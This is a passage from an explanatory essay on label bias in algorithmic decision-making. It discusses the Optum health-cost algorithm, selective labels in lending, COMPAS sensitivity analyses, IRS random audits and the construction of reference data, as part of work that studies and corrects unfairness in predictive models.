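Both results can hold because the hospital's Black patients had lower medical costs than equally ill White patients. The difference was $1,801 a year between patients with the same number of chronic conditions, and $1,144 between those with the same specific illnesses. Black patients had lower costs for surgery and specialists, but higher costs for emergency visits and dialysis. All the patients had insurance, so the researchers point to other barriers, such as transport, childcare, distrust of doctors and discrimination by doctors. An accurate forecast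 of costs therefore underestimated Black patients' needs.

To estimate how many people this affected, the researchers replaced White patients just above the threshold with sicker Black patients just below it, until the patients at the margin were equally ill. Among patients who qualified automatically, the Black share rose from 17.7% to 46.5%.

They also trained three new models on the same kind of data, changing only the label, and tested them on patients left out of the training data. "Avoidable costs" are the costs of emergency visits and hospital stays.

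| Label | Black share of the top 3% by risk | Share of all costs in that top 3% | Share of all active chronic conditions in that top 3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total costs | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
| Avoidable costs | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

Changing the label from costs to chronic conditions nearly doubled the Black share of the highest-risk group, to 26.7%. That is well below the 46.5% from the swapping exercise, but the two figures are not directly comparable because the exercise used the illnesses patients turned out to have, whereas a model has to predict them. Chronic conditions are also an imperfect label, since a condition usually has to be diagnosed to be counted.

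Morse's *Study finds racial bias in Optum algorithm* reports that Optum, which sold the algorithm, called the study's conclusions "misleading", saying that health systems use much more than costs to select patients. At the hospital in the study, the other information made little difference. Of the patients doctors enrolled, 19.2% were Black. Picking at random among patients with similar scores would have given 18.3%, and picking those with the worst predicted health among them would have given 26.9%.

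The algorithm's manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3,695,943 insured patients and confirmed the result. At equal scores, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients. Working with the researchers, the company tried a label that combined health with costs, and the excess fell to 7,758, a reduction of 84%.

Developers continued to use costs as a label after that experiment. In his written testimony to the US Senate, *AI will transform medicine and the health care system*, Obermeyer (2024) stated that many of the biased algorithms were still in use and that many developers were presenting cost forecasts as forecasts of "health needs". KFF Health News' *Senators Weigh Whether Health Care AI Needs a Leash* reports that he told senators it was unclear whether the algorithm in the 2019 study was still on the market. KFF Health News' *After Election Win, California's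 AG Turns to Investigating Hospital Algorithms* reports that California's attorney general had meanwhile opened an investigation into hospital algorithms, which he believed to be the first of its kind.

A related problem is arising in Medicaid, the American public insurance program for people with low incomes. Under a 2025 law, states must by January 2027 require many adults to work or do similar activities to keep their coverage, with exemptions for the "medically frail". States look for frail people in insurance claims, mostly with algorithms adapted from tools that predict deaths or spending. In *Redesigning Medicaid frailty algorithms*, Basu and Berkowitz (2026) simulated the algorithms of 17 states and estimated that the algorithms identify 31% of adults with a disability on average, and 14% in Florida and Arizona. The estimated rate was 39% for White adults and 26% for Black adults.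 This racial gap is weak evidence, however, because the simulation assumed that claims reveal a White person's condition 72% of the time and a Black person's 58% of the time. The overall rate is also low partly because the simulation used a survey definition of disability that is broader than the states' definitions of frailty.

A hospital that links claims to clinical records can check a cost label before using it. *AI and the Reproduction of Health Inequity* argues that such a check would have exposed the problem in Optum's algorithm before deployment. The check is possible only if someone has collected alternative labels, but it need not involve many patients. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* compares the three labels in the table using 1,024 patients, about 3% of the available data.

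### Better test results from a worse model

In the label experiment, the model trained on total costs was best at finding expensive patients. A developer who tested only for that would have chosen it over the model that found more illness. The same thing can happen when developers choose features.

Developers often give a model all the data they have, assuming that a useless feature does no harm. *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* (Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel, 2024) shows that this assumption can fail when the label is a proxy. For example, suppose two districts have equal numbers of people who were each arrested once last year, and half of each group will offend again. If police catch 80% of the repeat offenders in the first district and 20% in the second, 40% of the first group and 10% of the second will be re-arrested.

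A model given the district predicts 40% and 10%, which matches the arrest rates exactly. A model without it predicts 25% for everyone, which is less accurate for arrests but closer to the true offending rate of 50%, with an average squared error of 0.0625 instead of 0.085. Adding the district therefore improved the test result but made the model worse at predicting offending.

Zanger-Tishler and colleagues prove that, for simple models of this kind, leaving out a feature improves predictions of the target concept if, among people who are alike on the other features, that feature is related to the label but is either unrelated to the target concept or related to it in the opposite direction. Developers can measure the feature's relationship to the label. Because the truth is unrecorded, they have to argue for its relationship to the target concept from what they know about policing or medicine.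 When the label differs from the truth only by random noise, more features generally help, as the usual advice says.

### Outcomes that nobody observed

So far, every person in the record has had a label, even if it was wrong. But lenders learn whether someone repays only if they lend to that person. Statisticians call such outcomes *selective labels*. They also arise in bail decisions, because a defendant who stays in jail cannot miss a court date.

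In this invented example, the last row is information that the lender does not have.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Loans made | 800 | 400 |
| Loans repaid | 720 | 360 |
| Applicants refused | 200 | 600 |
| Refused applicants who would have repaid | 80 | 440 |

In both groups, 90% of borrowers repaid, so the lender appears to apply the same standard to each. But 800 people in each group would have repaid, and the lender approved 90% of them in A and only 45% in B. If only 40 of the 600 refused applicants in B would have repaid, the approval rate among people who would have repaid would be 90% in B too, but the lender's file would look the same.

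*Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026) proves that finding no gap between groups among accepted applicants does not rule out a gap overall. Comparing true positive rates among accepted applicants cannot reveal a gap, because all of these applicants got loans and the rate is therefore 100% for both groups, whatever the lender did.

Lenders sometimes fill in the missing outcomes with a model's predictions. Valdrighi and colleagues show that errors in those predictions make the estimated repayment rate for a whole group wrong by *r* × *ε*, where *r* is the share of the group that the lender refused and *ε* is the average prediction error for those people. A given prediction error therefore distorts the estimate more for the group that the lender refused more often. Suppose the model predicts that 40% of refused applicants in either group would have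 repaid. That is correct for A, but the true figure for B is 73%. The lender refused 60% of B, so its estimate for B is off by 0.6 × (−33 points), or −20 points. The lender would conclude that 80% of A and 60% of B are creditworthy, when the true figure is 80% for both.

Even without assumptions about the unknown cases, the file limits what the true positive rates can be. In B, 600 cases are unknown, so between 360 and 960 people would have repaid, and the true positive rate is between 38% and 100%. For A it is between 78% and 100%. Because these ranges overlap, the lender cannot tell which group it treated better.

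Some conclusions can still be drawn despite the missing outcomes. Liu, Molinari and Velez (2026), in *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels*, study whether a lender could replace its current algorithm with one that is more accurate for both groups and has no larger gap in selection rates. They provide a test of whether the current algorithm could be among the best available under at least one way of filling in the missing outcomes. If the algorithm fails the test, they construct a single replacement that is better however those outcomes are filled in.

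For example, among 100 applicants of a certain type, half from each group, 90 got loans and 70 of those defaulted. Approving all 100 would be wrong at least 70 times, while refusing them all would be wrong at most 30 times, for the 20 who repaid and the 10 who got no loan but might have repaid. If outcomes were the same in both groups, refusing this type is more accurate for each group. It also leaves the gap in selection rates unchanged if the groups are the same size overall.

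Liu and colleagues get exact answers instead of ranges by assuming that outcomes are *missing at random*: rejected applicants would have repaid as often as approved applicants with the same recorded features. The assumption is reasonable if the lender decided using only the recorded features and every type of applicant had some chance of a loan. It fails if loan officers also relied on an interview that nobody wrote down. A lender can make the assumption true by approving some applicants at random, much as tax authorities audit some returns at random, but it has to accept the extra defaults.

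Selection can also begin before anyone applies. In *The Fragility of Fairness*, Fawkes, Andrews and colleagues (2024) give the example of a firm that women know not to apply to. Its hiring may look fair relative to its applicants because its reputation has already changed who applies. They also point out that a lender can influence the labels it later learns from. If it charges one group higher interest, more of that group will default, and the records will seem to justify lending to fewer of them.

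### How much label bias would overturn a finding

When nobody can measure *f*, analysts can use *sensitivity analysis* to ask how large it would have to be to change their conclusion. *Fairness Evaluation in Presence of Biased Noisy Labels* (Fogliato, G'Sell and Chouldechova, 2020) applies this method to COMPAS, a commercial tool that estimates a defendant's risk of reoffending.

In 2016, journalists at ProPublica reported that among defendants in Broward County, Florida, who were not re-arrested, COMPAS had given high-risk scores to a larger share of Black people than of white people. Critics of the report replied that the scores were calibrated for re-arrest. Later work proved that when re-arrest rates differ between groups, a tool generally cannot both be calibrated and have equal error rates. But both sides used re-arrest as reference data, which misses people who reoffend and are never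 caught.

Fogliato and colleagues suppose that police miss more white reoffenders than Black ones. For simplicity, they treat the record for Black defendants as complete and assume that nobody is arrested for an offence they didn't commit. They call the share of all white defendants who reoffended without being caught *α*. It equals the true rate of reoffending among white defendants multiplied by *f*, the share of white reoffenders who weren't caught.

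COMPAS passes a standard statistical test of calibration for re-arrest. If *α* is 7%, it could fail the same test for reoffending no matter which white defendants reoffended without being caught. At 4%, it would fail only if those defendants' scores fell in certain ranges. On a second test, applied to each of the ten score levels separately, 20 uncaught white reoffenders would be enough to make COMPAS fail if all of them scored 8, the level where the recorded rates already differed most. When the researchers spread them more evenly across the levels, it took 30. In each case, COMPAS would be underrating white defendants' risk compared with that of Black defendants.

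Error rates are just as sensitive to reoffending that doesn't lead to re-arrest. COMPAS gave high-risk scores to 23% of the white defendants who were not re-arrested and low-risk scores to 48% of those who were. At these rates, if 400 of 1,000 white defendants were re-arrested, 138 of the other 600 would have high-risk scores. Now suppose that 70 of the 600 reoffended without being re-arrested. The true false positive rate would be 26% (138/530) if all 70 had low scores and 13% (68/530) if all 70 had high scores. The true false negative rate could be anywhere from 41% to 56%.

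Fogliato and colleagues tested whether different rates of reoffending explain the racial gaps in COMPAS's error rates, as some people argue. They set *α* at 12%, which makes the two groups' reoffending rates equal. The gaps in error rates remained, and they grew for most ways of distributing the uncaught reoffenders across high and low scores.

Whether an *α* of 4% or 7% is realistic depends on the offence. Fogliato and colleagues cite evidence that unequal policing does not seem to be a major factor in arrests for violent crime. Surveys suggest that white Americans are at least as likely as Black Americans to use or sell drugs, yet Black Americans are more than twice as likely to be arrested for it. A finding of calibration is therefore more credible for a tool that predicts violent offences than for one that predicts any arrest.

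Label bias can also make a tool look unfair when it isn't. A risk tool built from Pennsylvania sentencing records seemed to overestimate the risk of white offenders. The records listed 13,552 white reoffenders. If another 1,001 had reoffended without being caught, the tool would be calibrated. That would mean police missed 6.9% of all white reoffenders. Lowering white offenders' scores to fix the apparent bias could then be a mistake, and would widen the racial gap in outcomes.

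Fawkes and colleagues turned this kind of analysis into general software and applied it to 14 datasets often used in fairness research. All 14 had label bias, selective labels or outcomes that the decision-maker could influence, and about 60% had all three. In a well-known set of census records, they allowed for 5% of labels being wrong and 5% of the population being missing. Under those assumptions, a model trained to have equal error rates across groups could have a gap as large as 100 percentage points.

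That is a worst case, which only a very unlucky pattern of errors would produce. Differences in selection rates were the most robust measure across the datasets because they don't depend on labels. Measures of how often the model's positive predictions are correct were the least robust.

Extra assumptions narrow the ranges, but a wrong assumption gives false confidence. When Fawkes and colleagues assumed that police miss reoffenders at random within each racial group, the range for COMPAS's false negative rate shrank to a single number. Random misses made the true positive rate reliable in the opening example for the same reason. Fawkes and colleagues recommend starting with as few assumptions as possible and adding others one at a time to see which ones affect the result.

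### Unrecorded groups and small groups

An organisation can run these checks only if it knows which group each person belongs to, and many don't. Ghazimatin, Kleindessner and colleagues (2022) note in *Measuring Fairness of Rankings under Noisy Sensitive Information* that collecting this information can be expensive, impractical or illegal. American credit law, for example, generally bars lenders from asking applicants their race. Auditors often guess people's groups from surnames and addresses instead, as St George's did, though for a worse purpose.

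Wrong guesses about which group people belong to can completely hide a gap between groups. In one example, a recruiting tool ranks Bob first, then Charles, Alicia and Clair, so both men are above both women. If software wrongly guesses that Charles is a woman and Clair is a man, the order becomes man, woman, woman, man, which looks balanced.

Ghazimatin and colleagues also prove that an auditor cannot tell from guesses alone whether a ranking is fair. Suppose the software guesses "man" for everyone in the top half of a ranking and "woman" for everyone in the bottom half. The auditor would see the same data whether the guesses are right and every man outranks every woman, or the guesses are worthless and sex has nothing to do with rank.

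An auditor can solve this problem if the errors follow a known pattern. In the interview example, the program selected 40% of men and 25% of women, a gap of 15 points. If software guesses sex wrongly for 10% of each group, regardless of who got an interview, the measured rates become 38.5% and 26.5%. The measured gap is 12 points, or 80% of the true one, so an auditor who knows the error rate can divide by 0.8 to recover the 15. But if the software makes more mistakes among people who got interviews, this correction is wrong.

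Even when an organisation records groups, some groups may be too small to judge. The interview program's gap of 30 points in true positive rates came from 40 able men and 40 able women. The usual 95% confidence interval for that gap runs from about 10 to 50 points. If the program had selected 5 of only 10 able women, the gap would still be 30 points, but the interval would run from −3 to 63, so chance alone could explain it. Groups shrink quickly when auditors combine characteristics, such as Black women over 60.

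Ferrara, Cozzi and Bonchi (2025), in *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness*, criticise the common practice of comparing a single measured gap with a fixed limit regardless of group size. One such limit is the American "four-fifths rule", which treats a selection rate below 80% of another group's as a warning sign. If an employer selects 40% of men and 3 of 10 women, the ratio is 75%, which fails the rule, though selecting one more woman would have made the rates equal. If it selects 50% of 100,000 men and 42% of 100,000 women, the ratio is 84%, which passes, though chance is very unlikely to produce such a gap in groups that large.

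Ferrara and colleagues use a standard significance test for large groups and, for small ones, a Bayesian method that stays reliable with few records. Ferrara adds in his doctoral thesis, *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026), that the approach gives the smallest gap an audit could detect in a group of a given size. With 10 able women in the interview example, that gap is roughly 33 points, so an auditor who found a gap of 20 points could not tell it from no gap.

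## Whether unbiased reference data can exist

A blind examination can show how many qualified applicants a college's assessors failed, but only if the examination itself is sound.

People can easily confuse whether any data can measure the world correctly with whether a correct measurement is the right standard when the world is unjust. Suppose the examination accurately identifies who could manage the course today, and fewer applicants from group B pass because their schools had no science teachers. The college still has to decide whether to select for present ability, and a better examination would not help it decide.

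### How people make reference data

Machine-learning researchers often call reference data "ground truth". The term has been used since the 1960s in remote sensing, where it can mean a measurement made on the ground rather than inferred from a distant image. Högberg, Johnson and Wagstaff (2026), in *Position*, argue that every such dataset is the product of people's choices about where and when to observe, what to record, which labels to allow and who assigns them. Other choices would have produced different reference data for the same task. The paper describes four ways of making reference data.

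Even direct measurement, which seems the most objective source of data, depends on choices about what to count and how to label it. Researchers who catalogued fresh craters on Mars counted a crater as fresh only if they had images from before and after the impact, so they left out recent craters with no earlier image, whatever they looked like. Another team trained a model to sort the Martian surface into 14 types of terrain, and it was right 74% of the time. When they merged the types into five, a new model was right 92% of the time. Which set of labels is better depends on which kinds of terrain a mission planner needs to tell apart.

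Experts supply the labels when labeling requires specialist training. A widely used dataset of mushrooms takes its labels, "edible" and "poisonous", from a field guide. The dataset's compiler labeled mushrooms of unknown edibility "poisonous", and users of the data can no longer tell which those were. Radiologists disagree about the same image, and a radiologist may read an image differently the second time.

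Crowd workers label data when the task needs only common knowledge. About 49,000 workers from 167 countries checked the photographs in ImageNet, and its creators kept the images on which enough workers agreed. Agreement is a weaker guide when the label is a matter of interpretation. Suppose ten people judge whether a message is abusive, and only the three who belong to the group it mocks think it is. A majority vote would label the message harmless and discard the opinion of the people best placed to judge.

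The fourth way is to generate synthetic data with a simulation or a generative model.

Högberg and colleagues give examples of what happens when people forget these choices. The creators of MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, shrank its images to 28 pixels a side because computers in the 1990s were weak. Thousands of models trained on MNIST still cannot read a larger image unless someone shrinks it first. In a more serious case, undocumented processing had made a public set of MRI scans artificially easy to work with. A model's performance fell by 47% when researchers applied it to newly collected scans.

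Högberg and colleagues answer four objections. They argue that good data do not simply represent the facts, because other defensible choices would have led to different data. Disagreements among radiologists count against treating an expert as an oracle who is always right, or as a neutral sensor. Collecting more data may improve a model, but somebody still has to choose what to collect. Documenting all these choices takes work, which they accept as necessary for using data properly. They want developers to treat a dataset as reliable only for a particular context, and to build several sets of reference data for the same problem and compare the results.

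### Constructed data can still be fair between groups

A choice can shape reference data without favouring a group. The rule about craters, for example, leaves some craters out without wronging anyone. So even if people construct all reference data, it does not follow that all of it is biased or that no set is better than another.

Jacobs and Wallach (2019), in *Measurement and Fairness*, use height to show the difference between errors that affect groups equally and errors that don't. If everyone is measured in shoes that add 2 cm, every measurement is wrong, but the gap between men's and women's average heights is right. On dating websites, both men and women overstate their height, but men do so more often and by more. If men add 3 cm on average and women add 1 cm, the reported gap is 2 cm too large.

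In general, if *e* is the error, a comparison of averages between groups A and B is wrong by

average *e* in A − average *e* in B.

The comparison can therefore be right even when *e* is never zero. But equal average errors are not enough for every purpose, because if the errors vary more in one group, more of its members may fall on the wrong side of a cut-off.

Reference data escape a particular injustice if it could not have influenced their errors. Examiners who cannot see names cannot mark candidates down for having foreign ones. UK Biobank took blood from every volunteer, so being tested did not depend on having a doctor who would order it. Both references have other faults, because exam results reflect the quality of people's schools and people who volunteer for research differ from those who do not. But the anonymous exam is better than the assessors' gradings for finding biased assessors,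 and UK Biobank's blood tests are better than medical records for finding missed diagnoses.

An auditor has to know how the data came about to make such a judgement. That is a good reason to document the choices behind the data, as Högberg and colleagues ask, and it is why documentation can show that one reference is better than another.

### Testing a measurement

Many target concepts, such as a teacher's effectiveness or a defendant's risk of reoffending, cannot be observed. Social scientists call them constructs and have long checked measurements of them. Jacobs and Wallach apply these checks to computer systems.

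The first check is *reliability*, which means that similar inputs give similar results. Tim Clifford, an experienced New York teacher, scored 6 out of 100 one year and 96 the next on a system that rated teachers by changes in their pupils' test scores. Teachers seldom change that much in a year, so the score was probably measuring something other than his teaching. In Britain, the Universal Credit benefits system added up a claimant's wages over a month that started on the date of the claim. Someone paid £1,000 on 30 March and again on 29 April could appear to earn £2,000 a month and lose benefits. Repeating the calculation with a different start date would have exposed the fault.

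A reliable measurement can still measure the wrong thing, which is a failure of *validity*. Jacobs and Wallach divide validity into seven aspects:

- *Face validity:* The results look plausible.
- *Content validity:* The measurement covers the whole concept and nothing else. Arrests fail as a measure of crime because they include false arrests and leave out crimes that lead to no arrest.
- *Convergent validity:* The results agree with other sound measurements of the same concept.
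- *Discriminant validity:* The results do not track something they shouldn't. Health costs fail as a measure of need because they also track access to care.
- *Predictive validity:* The results predict other things related to the concept. The cost forecasts fail here too, when compared with patients' health.
- *Hypothesis validity:* The results support well-founded ideas about the concept, such as the link between low social status and poor health.
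- *Consequential validity:* Using the measurement does not have effects that people would reject.

Convergent validity, the agreement between different measures of the same thing, can be misleading. A risk score based on arrests will probably agree with other scores based on arrests, because all of them reflect the same policing. Agreement is more convincing when the measures have different weaknesses.

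Jacobs and Wallach stress that validity is a matter of degree. An auditor should therefore ask which errors a reference contains and whether they matter for the audit, instead of looking for a reference with no errors. According to *Measurement Without Validity* (2026), people who evaluate AI systems have paid limited attention to whether their tests measure what they are supposed to.

### Random tax audits

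The IRS, the American tax authority, learns how much tax people underreport mainly from audits, and it chooses most of those on suspicion, so the results have selective labels. They also have label bias, because the IRS conducts most audits by post and generally disallows a claim if the taxpayer does not reply in time. A missing reply does not prove that the claim was wrong, and Black taxpayers are less likely to reply.

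Besides its ordinary audits, the IRS audits a random sample of taxpayers each year and checks their returns almost line by line. *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Tax Audits* (Elzayn, Smith and colleagues, 2024) used 71,878 of these random audits to study the ordinary ones. Its main data were about 148 million tax returns for 2014 and the 780,627 ordinary audits of those returns.

The IRS does not record race, so the researchers estimated the probability that each taxpayer was Black from first name, surname and neighbourhood. They then calculated the racial gap in audit rates in two ways, one of which should underestimate it and the other overestimate it. They checked this with records of about 2.5 million North Carolina voters, most of whom had stated their race. The true gap should lie between the two results, which put the audit rate for Black taxpayers at 2.9 and 4.7 times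 the rate for others.

Most of the racial gap in audit rates arose among people who claimed the Earned Income Tax Credit (EITC), a payment for workers with low and middle incomes. According to SIEPR's *IRS disproportionately audits Black taxpayers*, Black taxpayers made 21% of EITC claims but received 43% of the audits of claimants. Software selected most of the audited returns automatically, without using race.

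One explanation would be that Black claimants underreported more tax. Selective labels prevent ordinary audits from testing this. With random audits, the researchers could calculate the audit rate for people in each racial group who underreported a given amount, *k*:

P(audited | *k*) = P(*k* | audited) × P(audited) / P(*k*).

The random audits supply the last term. For example, suppose the IRS audits 3% of a group, and 20% of those audited underreported by $2,000 to $3,000. If the random audits show that 15% of the whole group underreported by that much, the audit rate for those people is 0.20 × 3% / 0.15, or 4%. In the real data, the IRS audited Black claimants at a higher rate than others at every level of underreporting.

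The researchers then simulated other ways of choosing whom to audit, keeping the overall audit rate for claimants the same. Two simulations ranked people by what the random audits had found, which the IRS could not know in advance, and the other two used a model's predictions.

| How the IRS chooses EITC claimants | Audit rate, Black claimants | Audit rate, other claimants |
|---|---|---|
| Actual practice | 3.00% | 1.04% |
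| Largest total underreporting | 0.74% | 1.63% |
| Largest predicted total underreporting | 0.45% | 1.71% |
| Largest overclaimed credits | 2.31% | 1.23% |
| Largest predicted overclaimed credits | 2.84% | 1.09% |

Targeting the total amount of underreported tax reverses the gap. The largest amounts come from people who hide so much business income that they seem poor enough for the EITC, and these people are disproportionately not Black. But the main program for selecting claimants to audit targets people who claimed credits they weren't entitled to. Many of those errors concern children, and the researchers estimate that about 27% of Black claimants and 16% of others had wrongly claimed a dependant.

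The random audits also help separate the causes of the gap, which is 1.96 percentage points. If the IRS could identify overclaimed credits perfectly and targeted only those, the gap would still be 1.08 points, so the choice of target could account for roughly half of the actual gap. Errors in predicting who has overclaimed may explain some of the rest. For example, the IRS uses birth certificates to check claims, and the certificates of children claimed by Black taxpayers are more likely to lack information about the father.

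Choosing people to audit at random removes the effect of past suspicion, but examiners can still miss hidden income. Research has found that they miss it mostly among people with very high incomes, so this should matter less for EITC claimants. Random audits also still rely on the law's definitions. An unmarried person generally cannot claim a partner's child, even if the couple live together and both support the child. Marriage is less common among Black Americans, which probably contributes to their higher rate of errors. Random audits can accurately measure how many people break this rule, but not whether the rule is fair.

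It also cannot settle which kind of underreporting the IRS should pursue. Auditing an EITC return with substantial business income costs about $370, compared with $23 for other EITC returns, so the IRS might have to audit fewer people if it changed its target. The researchers estimate that the extra tax the IRS found would exceed the extra cost.

### Asking people directly

Another way to avoid relying on an institution's records is to ask the people concerned. Doctors grade knee arthritis from X-rays, using a scale developed decades ago in white British populations. Black patients report more pain than other patients with the same grade, and earlier research pointed to causes outside the knee, such as stress.

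*Enabling Fairness in Healthcare Through Machine Learning* discusses an algorithm that researchers built to reduce this disparity. They trained a neural network on knee X-rays to predict how much pain patients said they had, instead of the grade a radiologist would give. Black patients' pain scores were 10.6 points worse than other patients' on a 100-point scale. Among patients with the same X-ray grade, the gap was still 9.7 points, so the grade accounted for 9% of the original gap. Among patients with the same score from the network, the gap was 6.1 points, so the network accounted for 43%. The X-rays apparently contain physical signs of pain that the standard grade misses.

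Patients' reports avoid the faults of the grading scale but reflect any differences in how people rate pain. If one group gave higher ratings for the same pain, the network could learn to recognise the group from the X-ray and raise that group's scores. The researchers checked for this and found that the network also predicted pain better than the grade did within each racial group. Still, it explained only 16% of the variation in pain between patients, compared with 10% for the grade, and they could not tell which features it relied on.

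With better labels, the training data still needed to be diverse. A network trained on data that included no Black patients explained 2.3 times as much of the racial gap as the grade did. Networks trained on equally large but diverse datasets explained 4.9 times as much as the grade did.

In The Science Writer's *A.I. Tool Narrows Pain Disparity for Black Patients with Knee Osteoarthritis*, Kelli Allen, a rheumatology professor who was not involved in the work, argues that X-rays will never perfectly match the experience of pain and that patients' own reports will always be the best measure. Her argument is strong in the case of pain, because only the patient feels it. It applies less well to conditions such as early kidney disease, which people can have without noticing.

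For crime, the alternatives to arrest records are surveys of victims and surveys in which people report their own offences. A victim survey can count crimes that nobody reported to the police, regardless of where officers patrol or whom they arrest. Its results depend on what people remember, what they regard as a crime and whether they are willing to talk about it. It also misses murder and offences without a direct victim, such as drug possession. Because many victims never see the offender, a victim survey is more useful for checking a model that predicts where burglaries happen than one that predicts who will reoffend.

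Drug use can be measured through surveys of people's own behaviour, and Lum and Isaac relied on one in Oakland. But people may lie in surveys, and members of a heavily policed group have more reason to. Imagine two groups, the second more heavily policed, in which 20% of people use drugs. If 90% of users in the first group and 75% in the second admit it in a survey, the survey will show rates of 18% and 15%. If the police arrest 2% of users in the first group and 6% in the second, arrest data will make drug use look three times as common in the second group. Both sources are biased, but the survey is much closer to the true, equal rates.

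The two errors in this example are also in opposite directions. If an auditor has good reason to expect this, the true difference between the groups should lie between the differences the two sources show, as the true gap in tax audits lay between two estimates.

Self-description is usually better than guesswork for race and gender too. Jacobs and Wallach recommend it where possible, and some image collections made with their subjects' consent use it.

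### Synthetic data

With synthetic data, the developer can know the right answer because she put it there. Högberg and colleagues mention researchers who inserted artificial cancer nodules into real chest images to test how well people and software could find them. The researchers knew where each nodule was, so they did not have to rely on radiologists to agree. But they still had to decide what a nodule looks like, and a detector could do well on their nodules and miss real ones that look different.

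Synthetic data can test a method for correcting bias. A developer could invent 1,000 applicants from one group, make 400 of them qualified, and then mark 160 of those 400 as failures. If her method recovers roughly 400 qualified people, it works for that pattern of errors. She cannot learn from this test whether real assessors failed 160 qualified people, or whether they chose whom to fail in the same way.

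Developers also generate synthetic records to supplement real ones, for example to fill gaps in medical data. Experts may then have to label the new records, which brings back the problems of expert labels. If a developer trains the generator on old decisions and also uses it to produce the labels, the generator will tend to repeat the old bias. For example, if a hospital undertested one group, it could generate a million new patient records from its files and that group would still look too healthy.

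### Two assumptions about groups

Even with good reference data for some people, a developer has to make assumptions about everyone else. In *On the (im)possibility of fairness*, Friedler, Scheidegger and Venkatasubramanian (2016) distinguish the qualities a decision-maker cares about from the data that stand in for them and from the decision itself. A college might care about perseverance but have only questionnaire results to use in deciding whom to admit. Nobody can observe such qualities directly, so any guarantee that the decisions are fair rests on an assumption about them. The paper identifies two such assumptions that researchers often make without saying so.

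The first assumption, "what you see is what you get", is that the data reflect people's true qualities closely enough to compare them correctly. The second, "we're all equal", is that the groups have nearly the same distribution of those qualities, whatever the data show. *Avoiding Disparity Amplification under Different Worldviews* (2018) defines the first as *Y′* = *Y* and the second as *Y* being independent of *G*, where *Y* is the true outcome, *Y′* is the recorded outcome and *G* is a person's group.

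Both claims are true if the groups are equal and the record is accurate, and both are false if the groups differ and the record exaggerates the difference.

Friedler and colleagues prove that the two assumptions require different procedures. If the data are accurate, a decision-maker should treat people with similar data similarly. If the groups are equal, it should give them similar outcomes overall. Using the wrong procedure does harm. Suppose the college has 640 places and its record lists 400 qualified applicants from group A and 240 from group B. If the record is right, admitting 320 people from each group would mean rejecting 80 qualified people from A and accepting 80 unqualified people from B. If 400 people in each group are actually qualified, following the record would mean rejecting 160 qualified people, all from B.

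The college can infer from the assumption of equality that its assessors wrongly failed 160 people in B, but not which of the 760 failed applicants they are.

The case for trusting the record is strongest when a decision depends on what will happen. A lender, for example, needs to know who will repay, and a loan that someone cannot repay harms the borrower too. But people often assume data are accurate without checking. Friedler and colleagues cite research suggesting that verbal questions in the SAT, an American college admissions test, work differently for African-American students, which casts doubt on the scores as a measure of their ability.

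A record can also be accurate for one target concept and misleading for another. *The Flawed Foundations of Fair Machine Learning* (2023) illustrates the first assumption with the idea that loan default approximates creditworthiness. In the earlier example of two districts, equally careful borrowers defaulted at rates of 20 and 70 per 1,000 because those in the second district had fewer savings. The record is right if "creditworthy" means likely to repay, but wrong about the second district if it means responsible with money.

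The assumption of equality comes in two versions. The factual version is that the groups are alike in what matters, and that gaps in the data come from how institutions produced the data. It is most convincing when there is independent evidence of distortion, as at St George's, and no good evidence that the groups differ. Its weakness is that groups do differ in many outcomes, often because of past injustice, and ignoring those differences can hurt the people who suffered it. At the expected rates Tran and colleagues used, 186 of 1,000 Black patients and 100 of 1,000 white patients would have Alzheimer's disease. A model that had to diagnose the same number in each group, 143, would miss at least 43 Black patients with the disease and wrongly diagnose at least 43 white patients.

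In the moral version, the groups may differ today, but the causes were outside people's control, so a decision-maker should treat the groups as equal anyway. Friedler and colleagues point out that the mathematics is the same in both versions. They draw on the economist John Roemer, who argued that society should make up for people's circumstances until some point in their lives and hold them responsible for their efforts after that. People can disagree about where that point lies, but many would put admission to medical school before it and a surgeon's final examination after it.

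The best argument for the moral version is that without it, one institution's injustice becomes the next one's reason to exclude people. A bad school leads to a college rejection, then a worse job, then a refused loan, and each decision-maker can say its records are accurate. The objection is that treating people as equal does not make their circumstances equal. If the lender offers both districts the same terms, it can still expect more defaults in the second. Somebody has to pay for the extra losses, and the borrowers who default may be worse off than if the lender had refused them. Changing the loan itself, for example by letting people pause payments after losing a job, might help them more than changing the prediction.

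When past injustice has produced real differences between groups, whether to act on accurate data about them depends on what the decision gives people. If it provides help, such as medical care or extra teaching, accurate data on need will direct more of it to the group that injustice harmed, which is a reason to collect and use that data. If it gives out opportunities, such as jobs, loans or college places, acting on equally accurate data can carry the earlier loss forward. The choice is then who should bear that loss. Jacobs and Wallach argue that many technical disputes over definitions of fairness are really disagreements about values, like this one, and that stating them mathematically hides them from the people most affected.

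Some developers try to avoid the choice by altering the data to resemble a world without the injustice. For the second district, that might mean training a model as if only 20 borrowers in 1,000 had defaulted. But nobody can observe that world, and the figure of 20 is right only if the lack of savings explains the whole difference between the districts, which the lender cannot determine from its files.

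## How the bias is usually discovered

Arguments about what standard a record should meet usually start after somebody notices that a system treats one group worse than another. In many cases, outsiders noticed this after the system was already in use. The evidence for the common claim that this is the general rule is weaker than it appears.

### Who finds it, and when

Academics found the bias in the American health algorithm and journalists reported on COMPAS, in both cases after the tools had affected people. But a member of staff exposed the bias at St George's, and Amazon's own team noticed the problem with its résumé models within about a year of starting work on them.

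Incident databases can't show whether developers find bias before launch more often than outsiders find it afterward. The AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports of harm from AI, has a record of the Dutch childcare benefits scandal that covers the parliamentary inquiry, the government's resignation and the fines. That record exists because the harm became public. When a developer finds a biased label during testing and replaces it, there is usually nothing to report. Suppose developers catch 80 of 100 biased models before launch, and outsiders expose 10 of the other 20. The database will contain only the 10 cases that outsiders exposed. It would also contain 10 cases if developers had caught none of the 100 and outsiders had exposed 10.

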